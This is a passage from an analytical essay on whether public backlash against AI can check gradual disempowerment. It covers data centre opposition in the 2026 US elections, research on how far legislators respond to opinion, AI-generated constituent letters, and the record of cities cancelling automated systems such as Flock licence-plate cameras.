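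Races between candidates are a better test of salience, since voters have to weigh data centres against everything else a candidate stands for. In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Truthout quoted an internal Republican memo saying that data centres were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race. An issue can decide an election even if hardly anyone ranks it first. Brown won by 50.0% to 45.2% in the unofficial returns, and since each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, 2.4% of voters switching to him would account for his whole lead.

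It is much harder to show that data centres did decide this one, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Comparing candidates on the same ballot removes some of the effect of the national mood. The Village Reporter's *Current Unofficial Results From The November 3 General Election* shows that Amy Acton, who had proposed a conditional moratorium on data centres, won the governorship by 7.9 points. The Democrats running for Ohio's four other statewide executive offices finished between 3.5 points ahead and 1.6 points behind. This is roughly what we would expect if the issue helped Brown and Acton. But Brown was a well-known former senator, each candidate had a different opponent, and the other Democrats may have campaigned against data centres too.

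Candidates' behaviour before the vote is also informative, since they had reason to study their voters' mood. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced that it would stop issuing data centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report that his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and promised her own moratorium. Hinojosa won the election. Abbott's reversal suggests that he thought the issue was losing him votes, though it doesn't show that he was right.

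The effect may be weaker in other democracies. *Los estadounidenses respaldaron limitar los centros de datos en las elecciones* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, notes that surveys place the US among the developed economies where people distrust data centres most.

### The link between opposition and the vote

The August survey in The Conversation, which covered 1,000 American adults, comes closest to connecting opinion with voting. Among those who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican.

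That gap is weak evidence by itself, because 76% of Democrats opposed local data centres and only 52% of Republicans did, so any group of opponents will contain more Democrats. The researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, and found that opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic. This is better evidence, but at least two other explanations remain. Anger about the cost of living, or at President Trump, who had promoted data centres, could have made people both oppose data centres and favour Democrats. Or people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, since many Democratic campaigns talked about them constantly.

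Many opponents of data centres did not change their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that, in its exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

To better judge whether a proposed data centre changes how people vote, researchers could interview the same nearby residents before and after the proposal, and compare them with similar people in places without one. If vote intentions shifted towards candidates who oppose the data centre only near the proposed site, the proposal would be the most likely explanation. Because developers don't choose sites at random, the two groups of places would need similar incomes, politics and electricity prices beforehand.

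### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, funded by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei and others, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

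The success rates of 85% and 59% don't show that Leading the Future had more influence. In the general election it mostly supported candidates in seats observers considered safe, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The table shows how many wins two groups should expect if their money has no effect. Its numbers of safe and close seats, and the chances of winning them, are invented.

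| | Safe seats (95% chance each) | Close races | Chance in each close race | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group backing 48 candidates | 40 | 8 | 40% | 41 |
| Group backing 17 candidates | 5 | 12 | 45% | 10 |

Two groups that changed no votes could therefore have had the same records as Leading the Future and Public First. A fairer measure would compare each result with a forecast made before the groups spent any money. Even then, a winning candidate may not do what the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who ended up backing state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

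Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Miller and colleagues describe him as buried by the technology industry's money, but Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice as much, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Whatever caused the defeat, it may still discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. It also hurt the winning side. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees revolted.

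Spending had less effect on ballot measures that were solely about data centres. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns on these measures by about 100 to 1. The industry side lost almost all of them. The estimate comes from a group that opposes data centres, but the results would be striking even if the spending advantage were much smaller.

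Both networks promote AI and rely largely on technology money. They disagreed over how strictly governments should regulate AI companies. Neither offered voters a candidate whose main promise was to keep particular decisions in human hands, and that omission matters more for gradual disempowerment.

### Festus, Missouri

In Festus, a city of 12,000 residents, voters did treat a data centre as the decisive issue. On 30 March 2026 the city council voted 6–2 for an ordinance setting the rules for a $6 billion project on 360 acres. Eight days later, voters removed all four council members who were seeking re-election, and a fifth member resigned soon afterwards. Turnout was more than double the usual level, according to a resident quoted in KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026).

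KCUR reported in late April that the project was moving forward but faced a lawsuit by residents. In June the council voted 4–3 against letting residents vote on recalling the mayor and three other members, as Carbery reported in *Festus City Council derails recalls*. By August the mayor still had no plans to put a moratorium on the council's agenda, according to Carbery's *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*.

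Concern had therefore moved votes about as much as it can in one election, without stopping the data centers that voters were angry about. Part of the reason is legal. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects already approved projects, and that new local limits may even make those projects more valuable by keeping out competitors. WVXU likewise expects permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned.

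Voters in some Ohio towns had more effect by voting on the approvals themselves. Wilmington voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres next to a proposed data centre campus, and Ashville voters rejected their village's agreement with a developer for two buildings. An election indicator should therefore record a vote's legal effect as well as who won.

It is also unclear that Festus voters were rejecting AI. One of the four defeated members, Brian Wehner, had voted against the final ordinance, though he had supported earlier steps, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). Newsmax's *Mo. Voters Oust Half of City Council Over Data Center* (2026) reports that Rick Belleville, who won one of the seats by more than 40 points, told Politico that "the way the deal was handled" had caused the uprising. Residents had learned of the plan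 months late, and officials had called opponents "uneducated" in messages. Voters were angry at a local government that had stopped listening, and they might have been just as angry if the project had been a quarry.

### What the anger is aimed at

This bears on gradual disempowerment only if voters object to delegating decisions to AI, rather than to data centres' water use, noise and effect on power bills. The reasons they give are mostly of the latter kind. Among opponents of data centres in the Siena poll, 32% cited water or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, and 9% local economies and jobs. Another 18% generally distrusted AI, and 10% were concerned about its regulation. Since opponents made up 61% of the sample, about 11% of likely voters opposed data centres mainly because they distrusted AI, or 17% counting those concerned about regulation.

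The August survey showed a similar pattern. Environmental harm came first at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13%, and utility costs at 10%. Distrust of AI is also much broader than opposition to delegation; one Siena respondent mentioned only the film *Terminator*.

The ballot measures had the same focus. Ohio's 21 measures dealt with power demand, zoning, noise, tax incentives and the right to vote on large projects, and none regulated how the data centres' computers would be used. No town could put federal agencies' uses of AI on its ballot. Boudreau found that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day, so many people who oppose data centres evidently use AI themselves. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center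 projects in all 18 communities*.

The reasons people give for opposing data centres may understate their unease about AI, however, because people asked why they oppose a building are likely to talk about the building. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a convenient proxy for larger debates about the future. That seems plausible, since a data centre is one of the few parts of AI that people can see in person and a council can refuse to permit.

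An experiment could separate the two kinds of objection. Researchers would describe a proposed data centre to randomly chosen groups, keeping its water use, noise and effect on bills the same. They would tell one group that the centre would run AI systems that replace office staff, and another that it would store hospital records. Any extra opposition in the first group would be to what AI does. If both groups objected equally, they would be objecting to the data centre itself.

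Opponents of AI can reply that motives don't matter, because AI needs data centres, and a town that blocks one over its water supply still makes AI a little scarcer. Axios suggests that the movement could slow the American AI race. Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the US data centre capacity due by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, so a real moratorium there would matter.

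The same article reports that analysts expect projects may move to other states. A shortage of computing power would also affect AI uses unevenly. It would hold back the training of large models and any service that runs millions of AI agents, but a program that scores benefit claims needs little computing power, so an agency could keep running it through almost any shortage. Construction limits may delay some future delegation, which would help if institutions use the time to keep their staff and skills, but the limits don't return functions that institutions have already handed over.

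Developers have begun to offer concessions that will provide a rough test of why towns oppose data centres. Truthout reports that Amazon has promised cleaner backup generators and more disclosure about water, that Google will stop asking officials to sign secrecy agreements, and that Trump has urged AI companies to pay affected communities a "dividend". If towns start to approve data centres once developers cover the costs and negotiate openly, most of the anger in 2026 was about bills, water and secrecy. If towns keep refusing on those terms, it will be much more plausible that voters object to AI itself.

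## How legislators respond to opinion on AI

Legislators can do what most voters want for reasons other than public opinion. They may already hold the same view, or a large company may have asked for the same law. Political scientists therefore distinguish congruence, the agreement between policy and what the public wants, from responsiveness, the causal effect of public opinion on what legislators do. Researchers measure congruence by counting how often policy matches the majority's view. Responsiveness is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate what legislators would have done if opinion had been different.

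Backlash can check delegation only if legislators will sometimes follow the public over the objections of powerful opponents. Congruence may be enough for now to get the results the public wants, but if popular AI laws pass only because companies want them too, they will stop passing once the companies want something else.

### Getting what you want without influence

Suppose a legislature votes on 100 AI bills, and AI companies agree with most of the public on 80 of them.

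| AI companies | Public majority | Bills | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bill | In favour | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Accept the bill | Against | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Oppose the bill | In favour | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Oppose the bill | Against | 40 | 2 | 5% |

The public gets its way on 78 of the 100 bills, so congruence is high, but responsiveness is close to zero. Public support raises a bill's chance of passing by five points, both among bills that companies accept and among bills they oppose. Legislators pass 78% of the popular bills and 22% of the unpopular ones, but most of that 56-point gap is due to whether companies accept or oppose the bills.

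The ten popular bills that companies oppose matter most for gradual disempowerment. One might require a caseworker to decide every benefit claim, while a popular bill that companies accept might punish people who make fake videos of candidates. Averaging over all 100 bills hides the difference between these two groups.

Companies may accept a mild bill because they fear the public will demand a harsher one. In that case, a comparison that holds the companies' position fixed will understate the public's influence.

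### Whose preferences predict policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made this kind of comparison for US federal policy in 2014. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

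Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens predicted policy well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the affluent and interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other groups' positions held neutral, a proposed policy change had about a 30% chance of being adopted whether few or many average citizens wanted it. As support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

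Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to separate the influence of each group. Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which he set each group's true influence. When he gave average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over a fifth of trials. He calculated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result. That likelihood ratio of 2.5 would move someone who began with even odds between the two values to a 71% probability for 0.03. The data therefore favour Gilens and Page's conclusion that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", but much less strongly than their wording suggests.

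Bashir also found that average citizens got their way on 47% of the 185 questions where they and the affluent disagreed. This reply is weaker than it looks because it measures congruence (how often policy matched people's preferences) rather than influence. In those disagreements, average citizens more often wanted policy to stay as it was. American policy is slow to change, so they could have gotten their way on many of these questions without any influence.

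On AI, that slowness works against the public. Companies and agencies can hand more functions to AI without a new law, but people who want to stop them usually need one. Delegation can therefore continue while Congress is deadlocked, even if deadlock protected average citizens on older issues. Political scientists have found the bias towards high earners in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden as well as in the US.

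### Slow responses in the US states

States with conservative voters usually have conservative laws, but a state's history might explain both. To reduce this problem, Caughey and Warshaw (2022), in *Dynamic Democracy*, compared each state with its own past, using data from the 1930s to 2020. They combined many survey questions into a yearly score for how conservative each state's public was, and calculated a similar score for its laws. Then they tested whether a state's policy moved to the right after years when its public was more conservative than usual, allowing for trends that affected every state.

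Policy responded to opinion, but slowly. When opinion shifted by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely states and years typically differ), policy shifted by 0.08 standard deviations the following year. If the change in opinion lasted, the effect accumulated to 0.31 standard deviations for economic policy and 0.24 for cultural policy. The published coefficients imply that a little under two thirds of the economic effect occurs within five years. Individual policies match majority opinion about 40% of the time when an issue first reaches the agenda and 70% of the time three decades later.

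Caughey and Warshaw attribute at most about a quarter of this effect to voters replacing one party with the other. Most of it seems to come from politicians adapting to stay in office, as Greg Abbott may have been doing when he paused data centre permits in Texas. An indicator that counts only defeated incumbents would miss such changes.

These results are good evidence that American legislators respond to voters, but their slow pace is a problem. Legislators could respond to opinion on AI as reliably as they have on other issues and still act after entrenchment. For example, if an agency dismisses its caseworkers within five years of adopting a scoring system, there may be nobody left who can do the job by the time a law passes in the fifteenth year.

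Voters can sometimes act faster by bypassing the legislature. In Idaho, Utah, Oklahoma, Missouri and Nebraska, they used ballot initiatives to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Voters in states that allow initiatives could try using them to change how their state government uses AI.

### The thermostatic model

People can rarely say exactly how much regulation they want, but they can say whether they want more or less than they have. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat for this reason. R, the public's demand for change, is the difference between the policy people want, P*, and the policy they actually have, P:

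R = P* − P

If legislators respond, policy changes this year according to the size of last year's gap:

change in P = a + b × (last year's R) + other causes

A value of *b* above zero indicates responsiveness. For example, if the law scores 30 out of 100 for how strictly it limits AI in public decisions and people want 70, R is 40. If *b* is 0.5 and nothing else affects the law, it tightens by 20 points in the next year and R falls to 20. Soroka and Wlezien also give a version that multiplies R by the issue's salience, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a salience of 0.1, the same gap would tighten the law by only two points, which is one reason the low salience of AI in the 2026 polls matters.

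*b* can be positive even when legislators aren't responding to public opinion, because politicians and the public may both be reacting to something else. After a scandal over a faulty benefits system, for instance, legislators might have acted whatever the polls showed.

Soroka and Wlezien, in a later book also called *Degrees of Democracy*, tested the model on public spending in 19 policy areas across the US, the UK and Canada. They found that people tend to want less additional spending after spending rises, and that governments respond to what people want. The strength of both effects depends on how salient the issue is and how the government is designed.

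So concern about AI may fall after a law passes because the law worked. A campaigner who sees fewer people asking for regulation in polls may think the movement is failing even though it has got much of what it wanted. But the same poll result can have other causes, as the invented cases below illustrate.

| | Wanted policy (P*) | Actual policy (P) | What people think P is | Demand in polls | Real gap |
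|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 70 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| A strict law passes | 70 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| A weak law passes, but people think it is strict | 70 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| People get used to AI | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Demand in the polls falls from 40 to 10 in all three later cases, but backlash succeeds only with the strict law. The weak law that people mistake for a strict one is the most worrying case, because it removes the pressure on legislators without reducing delegation.

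To tell these cases apart, pollsters need to ask about a fixed policy as well as about change. For example, they could ask, "Should a person make the final decision on every benefit claim?" If support for that policy holds steady while demand for "more regulation" falls, people think they have got what they wanted. Researchers can then ask what respondents believe the law requires and compare the answers with the law.

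Voters are quite likely to misjudge the law. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, doubt that most people follow policy in any detail. They argue that people infer its direction from which party holds the White House, and that this works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides. AI has not fit this pattern well. In 2026 a Republican president promoted data centres while a Republican governor paused them. Federalism adds to the confusion, since a voter may hear in the same month that a state has tightened its rules and that the federal government wants to override them.

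### Evidence from AI policymaking

The most direct test on AI so far is Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify posts about innovation, ethics or international competition, then examined whether public and congressional attention rose together from week to week.

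In weeks when public posts about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about AI 22% more than usual. The increase was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, though the ethics estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Congress's influence on the public seemed small. When congressional posts rose by a similar amount, public posts rose by about 2%. A second model, which included newspaper coverage and effects in later weeks, gave broadly similar results.

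These figures do not show that Congress ignored the public's ethical worries. Members wrote only 413 posts about ethics in three years, the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be chance, and people who post under "#AI" are not representative of voters. The change over time is more informative. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to around half, while its share of public posts rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%, so something other than these public posts must have caused most of the growth in Congress. Posting about AI also does not show that a legislator will vote to limit it.

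Surveys of policymakers measure their opinions more directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. A majority also supported some specific limits, including stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%). Public concern rose in the same period, but officials had seen the same news as the public, so their views may have shifted without any pressure from voters.

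Two other answers give less reason to think backlash would succeed. Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 58% opposed a universal basic income. Many officials evidently preferred regulation to the kind of redistribution that Davidson's optimism partly depends on.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combined a survey of state legislative offices with case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2% of those invited, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. Both parties supported early AI laws, partly because sponsors could present a bill as a matter of, for example, insurance or transport, and avoid subjects the parties were already fighting over. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from mild measures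 to stronger ones. If the parties divide over AI, voters will more easily see which way policy is moving, but binding laws that need votes from both parties will be harder to pass.

Governments also ask for opinions directly, through public consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations on AI in Australia, the US and Colombia. Australia received 510 submissions, the US 326 and Colombia 73, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025). Most came from academics, companies and policy specialists. The American request contained 52 technical sub-questions, and Colombia published its draft plan only two days before the consultation. Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia made limited changes in response to submissions and that the other two countries made no clear ones.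 In a separate study of American policy on openly available AI models, Aaronson called the government's dialogue with commenters dysfunctional, according to the Elliott School's *The US Government's Response to Public Comment on AI* (2025).

These consultations are poor evidence of whether officials respond to the public, because so few ordinary people took part. An official who ignored all 326 American submissions might still have followed the polls. The consultations do show that a worried majority cannot expect to change AI policy through public comment, at least in this form.

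None of this research isolates the effect of opinion on a vote. Researchers could come closer by polling every district before a vote on an AI bill and sending the accurate local result to a randomly chosen half of the legislators. If those who received it voted with their district more often than the others, opinion would have changed votes. The experiment would be most informative on a bill that AI companies opposed.

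### What recent decisions bind

Spending is easy to track because governments publish budgets. For AI, researchers have to estimate P by classifying each decision according to what it requires. A symbolic decision changes nobody's legal duties. A procedural decision requires someone to disclose, test or report something, or settles who may write the rules, but still allows any function to be delegated to an AI system. A decision is binding on delegation if it reserves a named function, or the final say in it, for people.

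In August 2025, Illinois passed a binding law that barred AI systems from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. California's legislature passed a binding bill that autumn to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The table applies the codes to some of the most prominent American decisions since July 2025.

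| Decision | What it does or would do | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | Procedural |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Tells federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws | Procedural, against limits |
| New York's AI safety law, signed December 2025 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Procedural |
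| Colorado's repeal, 2026 | Cancelled a law that included a right to appeal some AI decisions to a person | Partly binding on delegation, repealed |
| Maine's moratorium, 2026 | Would have paused large data centres | Binding on construction, vetoed |
| New York and Texas pauses, 2026 | Pause new data centres | Binding on construction |
| Three federal bills, December 2026 | Would let a new regulator block dangerous models | Binding on developers to varying degrees, pending |

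The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ban on state AI laws may not have been only a response to public wariness of AI. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had also objected, and they had their own reason to resist a loss of authority. The vote did not limit the delegation of decisions to AI, but it left states free to do so. Less than six months later, President Trump pursued much the same aim as the ban with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a legislature may hesitate to pass one that will bring a lawsuit. The order also called for a federal law to override state rules, except those on how state governments buy and use AI themselves, which would leave states free to keep their own benefit decisions with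 caseworkers.

New York and Colorado show that AI laws can be weakened or repealed after legislators pass them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law only after legislators agreed to make it more like California's milder law. Colorado passed its law in 2024, postponed it, and then repealed it. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* presents the repeal as a sign that policymakers are playing cat and mouse with the technology. A researcher who recorded only the original vote would have counted Colorado as a success for people who want limits on AI, so researchers need to track each law until it takes effect.

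Maine's legislature passed its moratorium in April 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay. She seems to have been partially responsive, accepting the general demand but giving more weight to one town's hopes for jobs. The pauses in New York and Texas went further than Maine did, but like the local ballot measures of November, they restrict construction and do not limit delegation to AI.

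Three AI bills before Congress are the strongest yet, according to the AI policy publication Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block individual models but would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. All three bills address how dangerous a model is, so a model that passed every test could still replace the staff of a benefits office.

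Legislators have acted on data centres and, to some extent, on the safety of AI models, but they have done little to ensure that people rather than AI perform particular functions. This is only weak evidence that legislators are unresponsive to public opinion, since voters in 2026 also complained mostly about data centres. A fairer test would need polls in many states, over several years, on specific limits such as requiring a person to decide benefit claims. Researchers could then check whether states where support rose were more likely to pass binding laws afterwards, controlling for which party was in power and what the companies wanted.

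### AI-written letters and comments

Legislators don't see P* or R, so they have to guess from polls, letters, phone calls and crowded meetings how many people care and how much. A long, well-argued letter used to be a reasonable sign that somebody had put effort into it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that AI breaks this link even if every sender is a real person with a verified identity. Once anyone can produce a polished letter in seconds, neither the quality nor the number of letters indicates how much effort people made.

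In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators could tell AI-written emails from human-written ones. They sent more than 7,000 legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early large language model. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. A reply suggests that the legislator's office took the sender for a constituent worth answering, though it doesn't mean that the email changed anyone's mind. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better than GPT-3 did and a campaign can use them at almost no cost.

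In a more recent case, from June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through a platform that uses AI to run advocacy campaigns. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it. The board might have rejected the rules anyway, and some of the other senders no doubt agreed with the comments sent in their names, but the board members didn't know how many did when they voted.

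Fake letters can mislead legislators about what the public wants. They can also do damage when nobody believes them, because sensible legislators give less weight to a source that has become unreliable. If letters reflect real opinion plus random noise, the best weight to give them is:

weight = variation in real opinion ÷ (variation in real opinion + variation in noise)

Suppose real opinion has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1. The weight is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If AI-written letters raise the noise variance to 4, the weight falls to 0.5, and legislators who rely on letters will respond about 38% less to a real change in opinion, even though they are just as willing to listen.

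Legislators can turn to evidence that is harder to fake, such as polls of random samples, ballot results and in-person attendance. But few districts have regular polls on AI, and people with demanding jobs or small children can't easily attend a weekday hearing. A ban on AI-written letters would also unfairly silence some constituents who write poor English and use AI to express their own views.

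Checking whether senders hold the views in their letters would be better than checking whether they typed them. An office could contact a random sample of senders by phone or post and ask whether they sent the letter and agree with it. If 10,000 letters arrive and 60 of 200 sampled senders confirm theirs, the office can estimate that roughly 3,000 letters reflect their senders' views, give or take about 600. Senders who don't answer make the estimate less certain, so the office should report them separately from those who deny sending a letter. If offices regularly published the share of confirmed letters, it would show whether legislators can still learn what their constituents think from their mail.

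## Attempts to reverse delegation and how often they last

Few laws reserve a function for people, but governments have often switched off individual automated systems without such a law. For example, in November 2026 San Diego's city council voted 7–0 to stop its police from using cameras that read licence plates and build a searchable record of passing cars. The city had switched off an earlier camera network in 2020 after residents protested, then later installed a new one. That history could count as two victories for residents, or as one victory that lasted about three years. To measure how often reversals succeed, researchers have to decide what counts as an attempt and how long its result must last to count as a success.

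### Grading an attempt

A reversal attempt is a specific demand that a named institution stop using a named system for something the system already does. Residents, courts, legislators or the institution's own staff can make the demand. A ban on a technology that nobody has adopted yet doesn't count, because there is nothing to reverse, and neither does blocking a planned data centre. Researchers can grade each attempt by how many of these steps it completes:

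1. Promised: someone with authority over the system votes, rules or announces that its use will end.
2. Switched off: the system stops producing output that anyone uses.
3. Still off after two years: neither the system nor a similar one has come back.
4. Done by people again: staff perform the function and make the decisions themselves.

Replacement by another automated system needs its own category. The original system may be gone for good, but people still don't perform the function. Counting replacement as success would overstate what opponents achieved, while counting it as failure would hide concessions, such as a new system that shares less data.

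Some functions can't return to people because people never performed them. No police force paid officers to write down the plate number of every passing car, so a city that removes its plate readers mostly ends the function. Researchers should record this as "ended" and rank it with the fourth step, since the public has still taken back control.

A decision to drop a surveillance system can take a long time to carry out. The council in Plymouth, Minnesota, cancelled its contract with Flock Safety, a company that sells licence plate readers to police, on 22 September 2026. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, the police chief heard nothing from the company's head office for more than a week and had his staff unplug the cameras. In nearby Dayton, Flock put a camera back into service after the city had removed it. Syracuse, New York, took eight months to leave Flock,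 and its police kept using the old readers until a reporter asked why, according to The Blaze's *Flock off, Axon on* (2026). A log of who searched the system and when would be better evidence that it was switched off than a council vote.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The Data Justice Lab, a British research group, has made the most useful collection of older cases. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the US had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and civic groups for examples, then searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They finished collecting cases in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

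Thirty-two of the systems were in policing and the courts, 12 in welfare benefits, five in child protection, four in education and three in immigration. Facial recognition made up about half of the policing and court cases.

Only 31 of the 61 systems were in full use when governments stopped them. Nine others ended after a pilot, and three ended during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive, though some may have ended informal police trials. The collection therefore contains 31 strict reversals, or 40 if pilots count.

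Redden and colleagues also recorded what influenced each decision.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civic groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
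| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

These add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so protest and poor performance often appear in the same case. Redden and colleagues warn that they could not always tell how much media coverage had influenced a decision. Of the 31 systems in full use, 17 had drawn critical coverage, and a government review or legal challenge helped end 18.

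"Legal action" also combines two kinds of power. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing, usually after years of campaigning. The other ten were legal challenges, mostly by people the systems had harmed or by unions and civil liberties groups. Council members face elections, so the council bans are better evidence that public opinion can check AI. Courts can protect a group that most voters don't care about, so the legal challenges are better evidence that AI can be checked by enforcing people's rights.

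### Why a list of cancellations can't give a success rate

Eight of the ten legal challenges succeeded, but that rate probably overstates how reliably courts stop automated systems, because Redden and colleagues looked for systems that governments had paused or cancelled. If claimants lost and the system kept running, the case would not normally be on their list. If there had been 30 such defeats, the true success rate would be 8 out of 40, or 20%.

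A success rate for attempts to reverse delegation has to include the failed attempts. San Diego's council voted to keep its Flock contract about five months before voting in November to end it. A list of cancellations would omit the earlier, failed attempt.

Researchers also need to count the systems that nobody has challenged. The share of attempts that succeed shows how often opponents win once they try, but measuring how much delegation they are undoing requires dividing reversals by all systems in use. The Beacon, a local news outlet, collected the data for this second rate in the Kansas City area. It asked all 77 cities with more than 1,000 residents for their plate reader contracts, and all but three had completed the request by publication, according to KCUR's *More than 2 dozen Kansas City-area cities bought Flock cameras. Here's where* (2026). At least 30 cities had bought Flock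 cameras, and four of them had suspended or ended their contracts after residents objected.

Four out of 30 is about 13%, but the success rate of campaigns against the cameras may be higher, because residents may not have organised in every city. If they organised in only eight, they won half the time. Council minutes and local newspapers would show how many campaigns there were.

TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties nationwide that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone. Flock replied that new city contracts had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one that year, and that more than 5,000 communities used its products. Outsiders can't check the ratio because Flock did not disclose how many customers it had gained.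 If the ratio is roughly right, delegation was still growing overall even as reversals became much more common.

The count of 214 also measures announced decisions more than actual shutdowns. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* combines terminations, suspensions and non-renewals, and generally dates them by the vote or announcement rather than by when the cameras were turned off. Other trackers have different totals because they classify cancellations differently, as Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* explains.

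Even a complete list of attempts to reverse delegation may be too short to support firm conclusions. Suppose researchers find 20 attempts, including the failures. Institutions switch off 12 of the systems, 8 of those are still off after two years, and people do the work again in 4 cases.

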